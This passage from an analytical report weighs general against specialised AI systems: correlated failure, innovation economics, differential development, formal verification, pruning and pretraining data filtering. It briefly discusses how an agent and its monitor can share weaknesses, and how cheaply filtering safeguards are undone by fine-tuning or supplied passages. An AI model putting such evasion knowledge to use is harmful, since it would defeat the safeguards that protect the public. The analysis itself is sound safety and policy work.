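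| How the ten systems are related | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Chance that all ten cause one |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.399% | Almost zero |
| Partly shared flaws | 0.13% | 0.03% |
| Entirely shared flaws | 0.04% | 0.04% |

For a given risk per system, sharing a base lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe but raises the chance that all the systems fail together. The expected number of catastrophes is the same in all three rows. If a single catastrophe would end civilisation, the bottom row is the safest, because the other nine systems could do no further damage.

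Building several systems on a shared base may raise the risk of each one. Attackers have more reason to look for a flaw that works against ten products than for one that works against a single product. But the lab has only one base to test and repair, so it could find the flaw sooner. Independence matters most when one system is supposed to catch another's mistakes. If an agent and its monitor each fail 10% of the time, both fail only 1% of the time if their failures are independent, but up to 10% if they have the same weakness.

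Shared problems also make a lab's benefits less predictable. If the returns on any two projects have a correlation of *ρ*, the formula for the whole budget becomes:

standard deviation = *σ* × √[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) ÷ *n*]

With a correlation of 0.5, sixteen of the lab's projects would have a standard deviation of 2.9 instead of 1, and adding more projects could not bring it below 2.8. Scherer warns that one organisation's attempts may be correlated because the organisation tends to favor certain technical approaches. Outside events can also affect several products at once. For example, a government letter led Anthropic to switch off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

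### Why markets may explore too few paths

Several labs might try more varied approaches than one lab would, but competition can also push them all in the same direction. Until the 2000s, almost all vehicle research went into petrol vehicles, even though people widely expected a large future market for alternatives. *Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2012) explains how a market can produce this result even when everyone in it looks ahead.

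In his simplest example, a scientist can improve the technology that customers use now or one they may switch to later. Improving the current technology earns money at once, while improving the later one earns nothing until customers switch, and by then someone else will probably have improved on it further. If that new improvement is large enough, patent law doesn't require its inventor to pay the first inventor. The first inventor may therefore earn nothing, even though society gains from both improvements.

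Suppose there is a 50% chance that customers switch and an 80% chance that others improve on the scientist's work first, and that each improvement raises quality by 20%. By Acemoglu's formulas, a success with the current technology is then worth 11 times as much to the scientist as a success with the later one, but only 2.7 times as much to society.

The same thing could happen in AI, where large language models are the current technology and rivals can catch up within months. A lab that spent years on a different kind of system might see others take most of the profit once customers wanted it. Acemoglu thinks researchers with unusual skills or beliefs partly correct the problem, because some will work on a neglected technology even if it pays less. He also says it is hard to know whether companies in the vehicle market explored too little. His argument gives a lab no reason to neglect a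 specialised system that already has customers.

### When to put more research into the harmful path

Acemoglu's argument for variety leaves out harm. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds that when the leading technology could be dangerous, developing an alternative isn't always the best use of researchers, even though it would be useful to have one ready.

In his model, two technologies, A and B, compete over two periods. They could be two ways of building AI. The more scientists work on a technology, the more likely it is to improve by one fixed step in quality, though each extra scientist raises the chance by less than the one before. Some industries are better suited to A and others to B. Either technology may turn out to be harmful, and people can find out only by using it.

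Suppose only A improves in the first period, so every industry uses it, and it proves harmful. Nobody has used B, which has a probability *µ* of being equally harmful. A planner who wants the best result for society must divide the scientists between A and B for the second period.

Let *Δ* be the size of a quality step and *δ* the harm. Gans assumes that the harm is at least one step but no more than two. A has taken one step, so it currently does more harm than good and industries should stop using it. One more step would make its benefits larger than its harm. The planner therefore compares two outcomes:

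value if only A improves = ½(2*Δ* − *δ*)

expected value if only B improves = ½(*Δ* − *µδ*)

The half appears because the technologies suit some industries better than others. If the planner starts with an equal split and moves a few scientists from B to A, it becomes likelier that only A improves and less likely that only B does. The chances that both improve or that neither does hardly change. The planner should therefore put more than half the scientists on A when the first value is larger, which is true when:

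*µ* > (*δ* − *Δ*) ÷ *δ*

With a step of 10 and a harm of 14, the threshold is 4 ÷ 14, or 0.286. If only A improves, society gains 3. If B has a 20% chance of being harmful, an improvement in B alone is worth 3.6 on average, so the planner should favor B. If B's chance is 40%, the improvement is worth only 2.2. The planner should then favor A, even though people already know that A is harmful, because A is a step ahead and B might be just as harmful.

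Gans calls this doubling down, though the planner still keeps some scientists on B. Scientists choosing for themselves may concentrate on the leading technology even more than the planner would, because they consider the average chance of success there and ignore how little one more scientist adds to it. Gans is wary of bans for harms of this size, and finds that making developers pay for actual harm works at least as well as a ban or a tax.

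The result makes sense for moderate harms. If a coding assistant introduces bugs but saves a lot of time, improving it may be better than starting again with another design. The result doesn't apply to catastrophes, because the model caps the harm at two quality steps. If the general agent's benefit of 60 counts as one step, a catastrophe with a harm of 10,000 is about 167 steps. Gans accepts that nobody should use a technology known to be harmful once the harm exceeds two steps, and that the case for bans is then stronger. Even the untried alternative would be worth using only if its chance of catastrophe were below 60 ÷ 10,000, or 0.6%.

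The result also depends on harm staying the same as the technology improves. Gans considers a version in which harm grows in proportion to quality. In that version, a further improvement can't make a harmful technology worthwhile, so the reason for doubling down disappears. This probably describes the general agent better, since an agent that is better at long tasks is also better at long harmful ones. A bad enough catastrophe might also leave no second period in which to move the scientists.

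### What one lab in a crowd should do

Society can have a varied set of projects even if individual labs specialize. Conversely, if ten labs all divide their budgets among the same three products, each lab looks diversified, but together they have explored only three ideas.

Each extra attempt at the same goal adds less than the one before. If every attempt has an independent 40% chance of success, the first adds 40 percentage points to the chance that someone succeeds, the second adds 24, and the tenth adds only 0.4. A lab that would make the tenth attempt could do about 25 times as much good by pursuing an equally valuable goal that no one else is pursuing, even with only a 10% chance of success.

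The danger from misalignment doesn't shrink in this way, because each system can go wrong by itself. A tenth independent system with a 0.0004 chance of catastrophe adds almost the full 0.0004 to the total risk. It adds little risk of misuse unless it is easier to abuse, because a criminal can already choose from nine similar systems.

Suppose rivals would provide nine-tenths of the general agent's benefit whether or not the invented lab built one. The lab's agent would then add a benefit of only 6 but still cost 5. If rivals would also create nine-tenths of the danger, the agent would add an expected loss of 4, and its score would fall from 15 to −3. If all the danger were additional, the score would be −39. A protein model that nobody else was building would keep its score of 2.8.

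A lab should still ask why others have left a field alone. If the rewards come too late for commercial rivals, as in Acemoglu's example, a lab with patient funders has a good reason to enter. If others have stayed out because they think the work is too dangerous, the lab that enters may be the one that has most underestimated the danger.

Specialising also makes a lab's income less predictable, which raises the risk that it goes bankrupt before finishing its work. The lab could limit this risk by running small experiments in several neglected fields, then spending most of its money on the one or two fields where they go well. That would follow Nelson's advice to try several approaches while each is still cheap.

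## Building protective capabilities first

Adding up the scores of separate projects misses cases where one project makes another safer. The hypothetical lab's general agent will have fewer flaws to exploit only if the lab's security tool reaches people and patches enough software before the agent does damage. The lab therefore has to decide the order of its projects as well as which ones to build.

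In a 2002 paper on existential risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. This approach is called differential development. In biology, for example, vaccines and sensors should come before new weapons. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent a technology with large commercial potential, because no ban is fully effective, but that people can affect how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what sequence. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes the passage in full.

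Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, suggest it as a guide for research funders, regulators and companies. They contrast technologies that increase a risk with three kinds that reduce it. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives examples of each:

- A safety technology changes the dangerous thing itself. In the 1960s, the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with locks that made them harder to misuse.
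- A defensive technology leaves the danger as it is and limits the harm, as seat belts do in cars.
- A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar power can in place of coal.

For an AI lab, a monitor that stops an agent's harmful actions would be a safety technology, and patched software would be a defence. A protein model could be a substitute if drug designers used it instead of a general agent.

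### How order changes value

Suppose the security tool would cut the general agent's chance of catastrophe by a quarter, from 0.004 to 0.003. The agent's expected loss would fall from $40 billion to $30 billion. The tool would save that $10 billion on top of its own score of $4.5 billion, which left out any effect on the agent.

It saves less if it arrives later, because it can't undo a catastrophe that has already happened:

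extra value of the tool = 10 × share of the agent's danger still to come

| When the tool arrives | Tool's own score | Agent's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 4.5 | 25 | 29.5 |
| After half the agent's danger has passed | 4.5 | 20 | 24.5 |
| After all of it has passed | 4.5 | 15 | 19.5 |

The lab may have to delay the agent so that the tool comes first. If the delay loses 6, as the safety test's delay did, it is worthwhile when the tool would otherwise arrive at the end, but not when the tool would otherwise arrive halfway, because waiting then gains only 5.

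The tool also helps if a rival releases an agent. Testing the lab's own agent doesn't make the rival's safer, but well-patched software resists attacks from both agents.

Building the tool first also changes which projects fit under a risk limit of 0.001 for the lab's whole programme. Without the tool's help, the best combination was the restricted agent and the protein model, which scored 19.8. If the tool also cuts the restricted agent's risk by a quarter, from 0.0008 to 0.0006, the lab can build both the tool and the restricted agent, with a combined risk of 0.0009 and a score of 23.5. The open agent, at 0.003, is still far over the limit.

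### Which AI capabilities to speed up

Many proposals for an international AI project would put all of the most advanced development under its control. *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, from the research organisation Forethought, objects that this would hold back the most helpful capabilities along with the most dangerous ones. Forethought worries most about AI that automates AI research, because progress could then become too fast for anyone to manage. It would give the international project a monopoly only on very large training runs aimed at automating AI research or chip design, or at producing something potentially catastrophic, such as engineered pathogens.

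Companies could still build ordinary products, such as AI for cancer screening. Governments would encourage capabilities that help people cope with rapid change: forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, rapid teaching for decision-makers, and finding deals that benefit both sides. They could pay for these with grants, prizes, or promises to buy access to a system once it meets a set standard. Forethought adds that a country can gain when its rival has some of these tools too, since an AI that finds good treaties is more useful if both sides have one.

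The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has published a collection of proposed projects called the Launch Sequence. It chose projects that companies are unlikely to pursue on their own and that someone could finish or fully set up by 2030. One would use AI to rewrite old open-source code in a language that prevents many memory errors. Others would sequence genetic material to look for new pathogens, or build a database for discovering antibiotics.

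The think tank includes the antibiotics project because it considers Bostrom's idea incomplete. It argues that focusing only on new risks neglects people dying of existing problems. It cites an estimate that a set of achievable medical technologies, including better malaria and tuberculosis vaccines, would save about 3.6 million lives a year. A lab that counts benefits as well as risks already allows for this, so the protein model may be worth building early even if it protects nobody from AI.

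Eric Drexler expects the order in which labs build capabilities to matter more as AI takes over building AI. Research leaders now choose projects partly by how difficult they are, because skilled people are scarce and experiments fail. *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation* argues that projects will become less difficult but will still differ in value.

Suppose a hard protective project would cost 20 and bring a benefit of 15, while an easy product would cost 1 and bring 4. Today the lab should build the product, because it would gain 3 from the product and lose 5 on the protective project. If automation cuts both costs by 90%, the lab would gain 13 from the protective project and 3.9 from the product. Drexler also advises teams to start on important problems before they become easy, because they can't tell how close a problem is to being solvable without working on it.

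His argument applies best to software. Automated research won't cut the cost of a respirator stockpile by anywhere near 90%. Automated research could also make dangerous projects cheaper, so if a lab waits for protective work to become easy, attackers' work may be easy by then too.

### Proving that software is safe

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. In its foreword to the Launch Sequence, the Institute for Progress wrote that verifying all the software in critical infrastructure would be extremely expensive, but that better AI might suddenly make it affordable. The Institute recommended preparing for that moment instead of paying for the work too early.

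The moment to build protective capabilities first may have come in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Such proofs used to take experts years.

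The project began with fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Passing one shows only that the inputs tried were harmless. Anthropic restated the expected result of each test as a precise claim that the compiled program will exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude then wrote a proof of each claim, and the core of the Rocq proof checker verified it. The work covered 239 tests and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

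AI suits this work because a wrong proof does no harm. Kleppmann (2025) pointed out in *Prediction* that the checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the AI try again. People don't have to read the proofs either, so their length isn't a problem. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs in Anthropic's project came to about 180 million lines. It also reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory flaw in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

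The proofs assume a single-threaded program running on a simplified model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor much less common than the x86 chips in most servers. The gap between RISC-V and x86 may close quickly. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a machine-checked proof covering a whole x86 program running on Linux.

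Deciding what to prove is harder. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to writing the right specification. A program can be proven never to crash and still show a stranger someone else's medical records. This is a logic bug, and Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

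A proof also depends on the software underneath it being correct. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a common compression library. The test exposed a memory flaw in the runtime of Lean, the language used for the proof. Verified programs rely on this runtime to run. Even so, a proof that rules out crashes on every input up to 64 megabytes removes a large class of attacks from the code it covers.

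### What attackers gain from the same skills

A finished proof that software is correct helps defenders and gives attackers almost nothing, whereas finding bugs helps both. An attacker needs only one flaw, while defenders who patch flaws one at a time can't tell how many are left. According to SC Media, suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in a campaign against about 30 organisations.

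Defenders can benefit more from a capability if they get it before attackers do. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote in the summer of 2026 that AI's cyber abilities were doubling about every five months and that Chinese and open-weight models were about eight months behind. At that rate, a defender with the best model has about three times the ability of an attacker with a model eight months older. But the advantage is temporary. They expected Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy models as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026, which left the United States about four months to prepare.

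Defenders have used the time mainly to find flaws and have fixed far fewer. By November 2, Claude models had found 37,966 suspected flaws in open-source software, according to a public count by Anthropic (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, some without outside review, and the maintainers had patched 629, or about one in eight. They may patch many of the rest later, since fixes take time, but an attacker with a similar model could look for the same flaws in the meantime.

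As early as May, Anthropic said that checking, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*). So defenders' lead in finding flaws doesn't yet give them a lead in security. A lab could help by building a tool that writes and tests patches, since a tool that only finds flaws adds to the backlog of flaws waiting to be fixed.

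Biology is worse for defenders. Fist and colleagues explain that AI can supply the information and practical know-how that attackers mostly lack, but can do less about the factories, equipment and stockpiles that defenders mostly lack. An attack also costs less than a defence and takes less time to deploy. How much AI helps novices make biological weapons is still disputed, and as of mid-2025 the measured effect was not statistically significant. But models have continued to improve on biology tests, including tests of laboratory know-how.

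The Institute for Progress recommends different strategies for cybersecurity and biology. In cybersecurity, speeding up defences may be enough, because defenders can deploy software almost as fast as attackers can. In biology, the institute would also restrict some capabilities and have companies that make DNA to order check their customers and the sequences they request. A lab that follows this advice might offer a bug-finding tool to defenders early but hold back a capable pathogen-design tool, even if it could help vaccine researchers.

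### Predicting which side a technology will help

Differential development depends on people being able to tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. Nielsen doubts that they often can, and gives five examples where informed people disagree: a nuclear force that can retaliate after an attack, a missile shield, brain-computer interfaces, vaccines and geoengineering. A country that feels safe behind a missile shield may be more willing to strike first, and a vaccine can help an attacker who denies it to the other side. Bostrom's own 2002 list of technologies to promote includes surveillance, which many people see as a tool of tyranny, and superintelligence, which Nielsen suspects few people would include today.

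Experts can also miss a danger. Sandberg recounts how Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop the stealth bomber.

Sandberg replies that prediction is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, as with a virus deliberately made more contagious. It is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. He considers general-purpose technologies the hardest cases because they have many indirect effects, both good and bad. By this standard, the security tool's effects are fairly predictable, but the general agent's are not.

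An early attempt to calculate the effect of faster AI shows how uncertain these judgments can be. GiveWell's *Differential technological development*, published in 2015 by a staff member at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, uses a survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophes. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI. Its model spreads the other 14 points evenly over 85 years and assumes that safe advanced AI would end those risks. Under these assumptions, getting AI a year earlier would avoid about 0.16 percentage points of other risk.

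A year of lost preparation also makes AI more dangerous. If it would take 20 more years of safety research to halve AI's risk from 5% to 2.5%, each lost year adds 0.125 percentage points of risk, and speeding up AI makes the world slightly safer on balance. But if it would take only ten years, each lost year adds 0.25 points, and speeding up AI makes the world more dangerous. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and GiveWell concluded that the net effect was unclear.

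It also listed reasons to distrust the model, such as the assumption that other risks are spread evenly over the century. The calculation concerns advanced AI as a whole, where the danger and the protection come from the same system. The question is much easier for a lab deciding whether to build a software verifier. Nielsen advises having independent people from varied backgrounds judge whether a project is protective, and repeating the judgment regularly. A lab could do this at every funding stage.

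### Separating protection from danger

Even when a lab knows which abilities are protective, it may be unable to build them without building others too. Mythos Preview's security skill was a by-product of other training, and the helpful abilities on Forethought's list might be just as hard to isolate. A system that forecasts world events and drafts treaties needs broad knowledge and good reasoning, which would also be useful for AI research. Forethought accepts that others might fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one, and that these problems may be too hard to solve. It still thinks the benefits of helpful systems could justify a small increase in danger.

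A reader of the proposal asked where to draw the line around AI that automates AI research. Forethought answered that laws against financial fraud work without listing every possible fraud. Only a few companies could afford the largest training runs, so inspectors could watch them closely. This is a reasonable answer for deliberate violations, but inspectors would find it harder to judge a company whose coding model had become good at AI research by accident.

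The invented lab can include this uncertainty in its calculation. Suppose there is a probability *p* that its security tool mainly helps defenders and cuts the agent's risk by a quarter. Otherwise it mainly helps attackers and raises that risk by a quarter. The expected effect of building the tool before the agent is:

extra value = 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

If *p* is 0.7, the tool adds 4 to its own score of 4.5. If *p* is below 0.5, building the tool first makes the agent less safe, and below 0.275 that harm is greater than the tool's own score. The lab can raise *p* by letting defenders use the tool before anyone else, or by building a tool whose output is useful only to defenders, such as a program that produces proofs.

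### Whether one lab can change the order

A lab gains little by building a protective tool that would have appeared soon anyway. If another company would release an equally good security tool after 30% of the agent's danger had passed, the lab's tool would save 3 instead of 10.

Slowing a dangerous technology is usually harder. Sandberg reviews past bans and finds that they tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority can enforce the rules. Nuclear weapons need rare materials, and few people want human cloning. Bans on file sharing and recreational drugs have largely failed because many people want them and can supply them cheaply. The largest AI training runs need large, visible data centres, but demand for AI is enormous, and a finished model is easy to copy.

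Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. An imperfect ban can still be useful, just as door locks are worth having even though they don't stop a determined burglar. Public opposition seems to have stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology, mostly by making them expensive to develop. Partial restrictions could similarly allow more time to build defences, though they are a weaker safeguard against a catastrophe that one uncooperative developer could cause.

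One advantage of speeding up protection is that it doesn't need every lab's agreement. Suppose ten labs decide independently, and any one of them can go ahead with a project. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous project safe, the chance that at least one does is 65%. If each has a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting a good protective project, the chance that all ten reject it is only 0.1%. Sandberg expects acceleration to work best on simple or neglected technologies that build on existing ones. He gives solar power as an example of steady support paying off, with prices falling by about 20% each time the total number of panels shipped doubled.

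The market won't necessarily provide that support. Nielsen observes that companies improve safety quickly when their own customers suffer obvious harm. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, crashed within a year, other manufacturers rapidly learned to build safer planes. Companies do much worse when harm is delayed, is hard to measure or falls on strangers, as it would in most AI catastrophes. A lab that wants to build protective capabilities may therefore have to get money from governments or charities, or accept earning less.

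### Getting defences into use

A defence has to reach the people who need it. The locks on American nuclear weapons spread slowly because the armed forces resented them, and Sandberg notes that officers may have set the codes to all zeros. Similarly, Anthropic's count of 629 software patches includes every fix that maintainers have released, but many users may not have installed them.

Verified software may spread even more slowly. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes that people may not adopt verified code even when it exists, and that old languages such as COBOL may lack verification tools. Governments buy new software slowly, and the Institute for Progress wants to start fixing that now, before the new code is ready.

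Building the security tool first is less valuable if some organisations don't use it. If only half of those at risk do, it saves at most 5 instead of 10, and probably less, because attackers will turn to the rest. If half the agent's danger has also passed by then, the saving is at most 2.5. The lab may do more good by spending part of the tool's budget on helping maintainers test patches and users install them than by making the tool find more flaws.

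## What it takes to make a strong specialised system

So far, the invented lab has been able to get a good security tool for 0.5, a tenth of the price of its general agent. A real lab may have to pay more. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the best AI systems in any particular domain are now general ones, and that most models sold as specialised are general models with some extra training. The tool's score depends heavily on its strength. A weaker tool with the same cost and danger but a benefit of 3.5 instead of 8 would score zero.

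### Why a narrow skill can need broad training

Michaud and colleagues invented a task to test whether a network can learn a difficult skill when trained only on that skill. Each example is a row of 68 bits (ones and zeros). The first four bits are switches, and each switch corresponds to a hidden group of four bits among the other 64. In a simple task, one switch is on, and the network has to determine whether that switch's group contains an odd or even number of ones. In the composite task, all four switches are on, and the network has to do the same for the sixteen bits in all four groups combined.

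The composite task is very hard to learn on its own. A network that has found fifteen of the sixteen bits is still right only half the time, so its accuracy doesn't show that it is close. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network that is also trained on the simple tasks can find each group of four bits first and then combine the four answers.

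When the researchers trained 40 networks on an equal mix of the four simple tasks and the composite task, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples, most of them within 200 million. When they trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, none learned it. The broadly trained networks did better even though only a fifth of their examples came from the composite task.

Those networks had two hidden layers, which are stages of calculation between the input and the answer. With one hidden layer, only 19 of 40 succeeded, and they took much longer. A second layer probably helps because the network can compute the small groups in the first layer and combine them in the second. But even the single-layer networks learned faster from the mixture than networks trained only on the composite task, so broad training must also help in some other way.

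Real skills may build on one another in a similar way. Nobody can find a subtle flaw in a program without knowing how to read code. But Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and say they don't know how strong the effect is elsewhere. They point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a huge body of text as language models do. Their task is also close to a worst case, since partial knowledge is useful in most real subjects. A medical student who has learned half the anatomy can answer some anatomy questions.

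### Cutting a specialised system out of a general one

If a skill does need broad training, a lab could train a general network and keep only the part that performs that skill. This is hard because skills are usually spread over many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many skills. One explanation is that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many of them. Ordinary training also does nothing to keep skills separate.

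Michaud and colleagues compared three methods:

- Pruning removes the neurons that matter least to the wanted task. A little retraining then repairs the damage.
- Distillation trains a small new network to copy a large one's answers, including how likely the large one thinks each answer is.
- Regularisation trains the general network further on the wanted task, with a penalty that pushes unneeded neurons towards zero so that the lab can prune them more easily.

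With regularisation, the network tries to minimise:

error on the wanted task + *λ* × (sum, over all neurons, of the square root of the neuron's summed squared weights)

The weights are the strengths of a neuron's connections, and *λ* sets how heavy the penalty is. The square root favours shrinking all of an unneeded neuron's weights to zero together over shrinking every neuron slightly.

The researchers first tried to remove one of two unrelated composite tasks from a small network. After pruning alone, they could often restore some of the unwanted skill, though this varied with the network's random starting point. After regularisation, they could prune more neurons and could not restore any of the unwanted skill.

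They then used pruning to make small systems. To reach 97% accuracy at recognising handwritten even digits, pruned networks needed fewer neurons and fewer examples than distilled networks or networks trained from scratch. They also pruned Llama 3.2 1B, an open-weight language model with about a billion parameters, to predict Python code. For a given size and accuracy, the pruned model needed much less additional training data than a new model trained with or without distillation. The comparison excludes Llama's original training, so it applies to a lab that already has a general model.

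The Llama results are less encouraging for safety. When the model was retrained afterwards, removing random parts of it worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. If the Python skill isn't confined to particular neurons, a dangerous skill may not be either. The researchers also didn't test whether the pruned Llama models had lost their other abilities.

Getting a specialised system this way means building the general one first. The invented lab would have to spend 5 on the agent before it could extract a security tool from it. It wouldn't have to release the agent, but someone could steal it, and managers who had paid for it would be tempted to sell it.

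Michaud and colleagues end by asking what general ability consists of. If it is a large collection of separate skills, a lab should eventually be able to move the ones it wants into a small system. If it comes from a single method of reasoning that works everywhere, a strong specialised system may have to contain most of a general one.

### Leaving out one dangerous domain

A lab can also keep the broad training and leave out only the domain it considers dangerous. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They used a language model to list key terms from about 24,000 papers on dual-use biology. Their stricter filter removed every pre-training document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. In the last stage of training, a milder version used a second model to keep harmless documents that the stricter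 filter would have removed. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The researchers tested the models on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous biological knowledge. The standard set of questions was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. They removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder test that didn't show the model the answer choices, and the filtered models scored about as well as chance. They found no loss in unrelated abilities.

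The effect also lasted longer than that of earlier methods. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid the main rival method but did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models.

Filtering still gives little protection against a capable attacker. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that undoing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had a suitable dataset. O'Brien and colleagues expect the dataset to be the main obstacle, because a harmless substitute for it and the accompanying test questions cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtering therefore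 probably stops only people who lack the expertise to collect the missing material.

A filtered model can also use information that it didn't learn in training. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their models a relevant passage, the models answered well, and an agent with web search could find such passages itself. The researchers reply that a person could run the same search without the model. That is reasonable for a small model that mostly repeats what it reads, but less reassuring for a strong agent that can combine hundreds of papers. Adding another safeguard after training made the models worse at using the passages, but no combination of safeguards withstood both further training and a supplied passage.

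Later results vary a good deal. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of useful abilities. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the knowledge that the test could detect. Even the unfiltered model had so little of this knowledge that the result is weak evidence about stronger models. Choosing a filter was also hard. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents made the results worse when the researchers added it to the one they were using.

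*DETER* gives figures for active suppression. Every 50 steps of pre-training, the researchers added one step that trained the model to predict medical documents less accurately. A model with about a billion parameters then needed 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. The smallest model needed only three times as much. But the larger model still caught up after about 2 million tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of the text in its pre-training. It also lost somewhat more ability in biology than it would have with filtering alone.

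Bengio and colleagues report that filtering training data does more to limit broad domains of knowledge than narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness can arise from almost anything. Filtering may also help a model recognise dangerous questions. In one test, Rathi and Radford removed medical tokens and then trained the model to refuse medical questions. It refused about twice as many as an unfiltered model did.

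The hardest domains to leave out are those that overlap with useful ones. A lab could delete every article about hacking and still get a model that finds security flaws because it understands code. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that passed a filter, and whether filtering one domain can damage the model's abilities in another.

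Outsiders also can't see how well filtering works in the largest models. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of the training data for its open-weight model. But Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pre-training, partly because of competition and copyright.

### General and specialised systems on the same tasks

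*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) tests the value of specialising a model. OpenAI started with o1, a general model that reasons at length before answering. It trained a copy, o1-ioi, further on programming and gave it a hand-designed strategy for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. For each part of a problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs, grouped those that behaved alike, and ranked the groups to choose which programs to submit. OpenAI then compared o1-ioi with o3, a newer general model without a hand-designed strategy.

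| System | Rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site | Score in the 2024 olympiad with 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| o1, general | 1673 | Not given |
| o1-ioi, specialised | 2214 | 213 |
| o3, general | 2724 | 396 |

A gold medal required a score of about 360. Specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points, but o3's rating was another 510 points higher. o3 had also learned some useful tricks that no one had designed, such as writing a slow but simple program to check the answers of a fast one.

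The comparison isn't a fair test of generality, because o3 was newer and had much more training, and because o1-ioi was itself a fine-tuned general model, not a system that had learned only programming. But a lab deciding whether to specialise faces much the same comparison, because its rivals will keep improving their general models while it works. If a new general model will soon do better, the specialised one has to earn back its cost quickly.

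Specialised methods can still help a weaker general model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) took an open-weight general model from OpenAI and added a method for generating, grouping and ranking programs, similar to the one o1-ioi used. The combined system reached gold-medal level in the 2025 olympiad. The added method required no new pre-training, so a lab could drop it once a better model arrived.

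In 2026, GPT-Rosalind was only slightly better than the general-purpose GPT-5.5 in the life sciences, but even a small improvement may be worth paying for if it prevents a failed experiment.

General agents have also begun to do their own scientific searches. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the system did, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

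Credit for the discovery is disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't see them.

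If Mestre is right about the guidance, the agents carried out a search that experts had directed. That is still useful, but it is much less than an independent discovery. Either way, nobody ran a specialised system on the same search, so we can't conclude from this case that general agents are better at it than specialised ones.

### Where specialised systems lead

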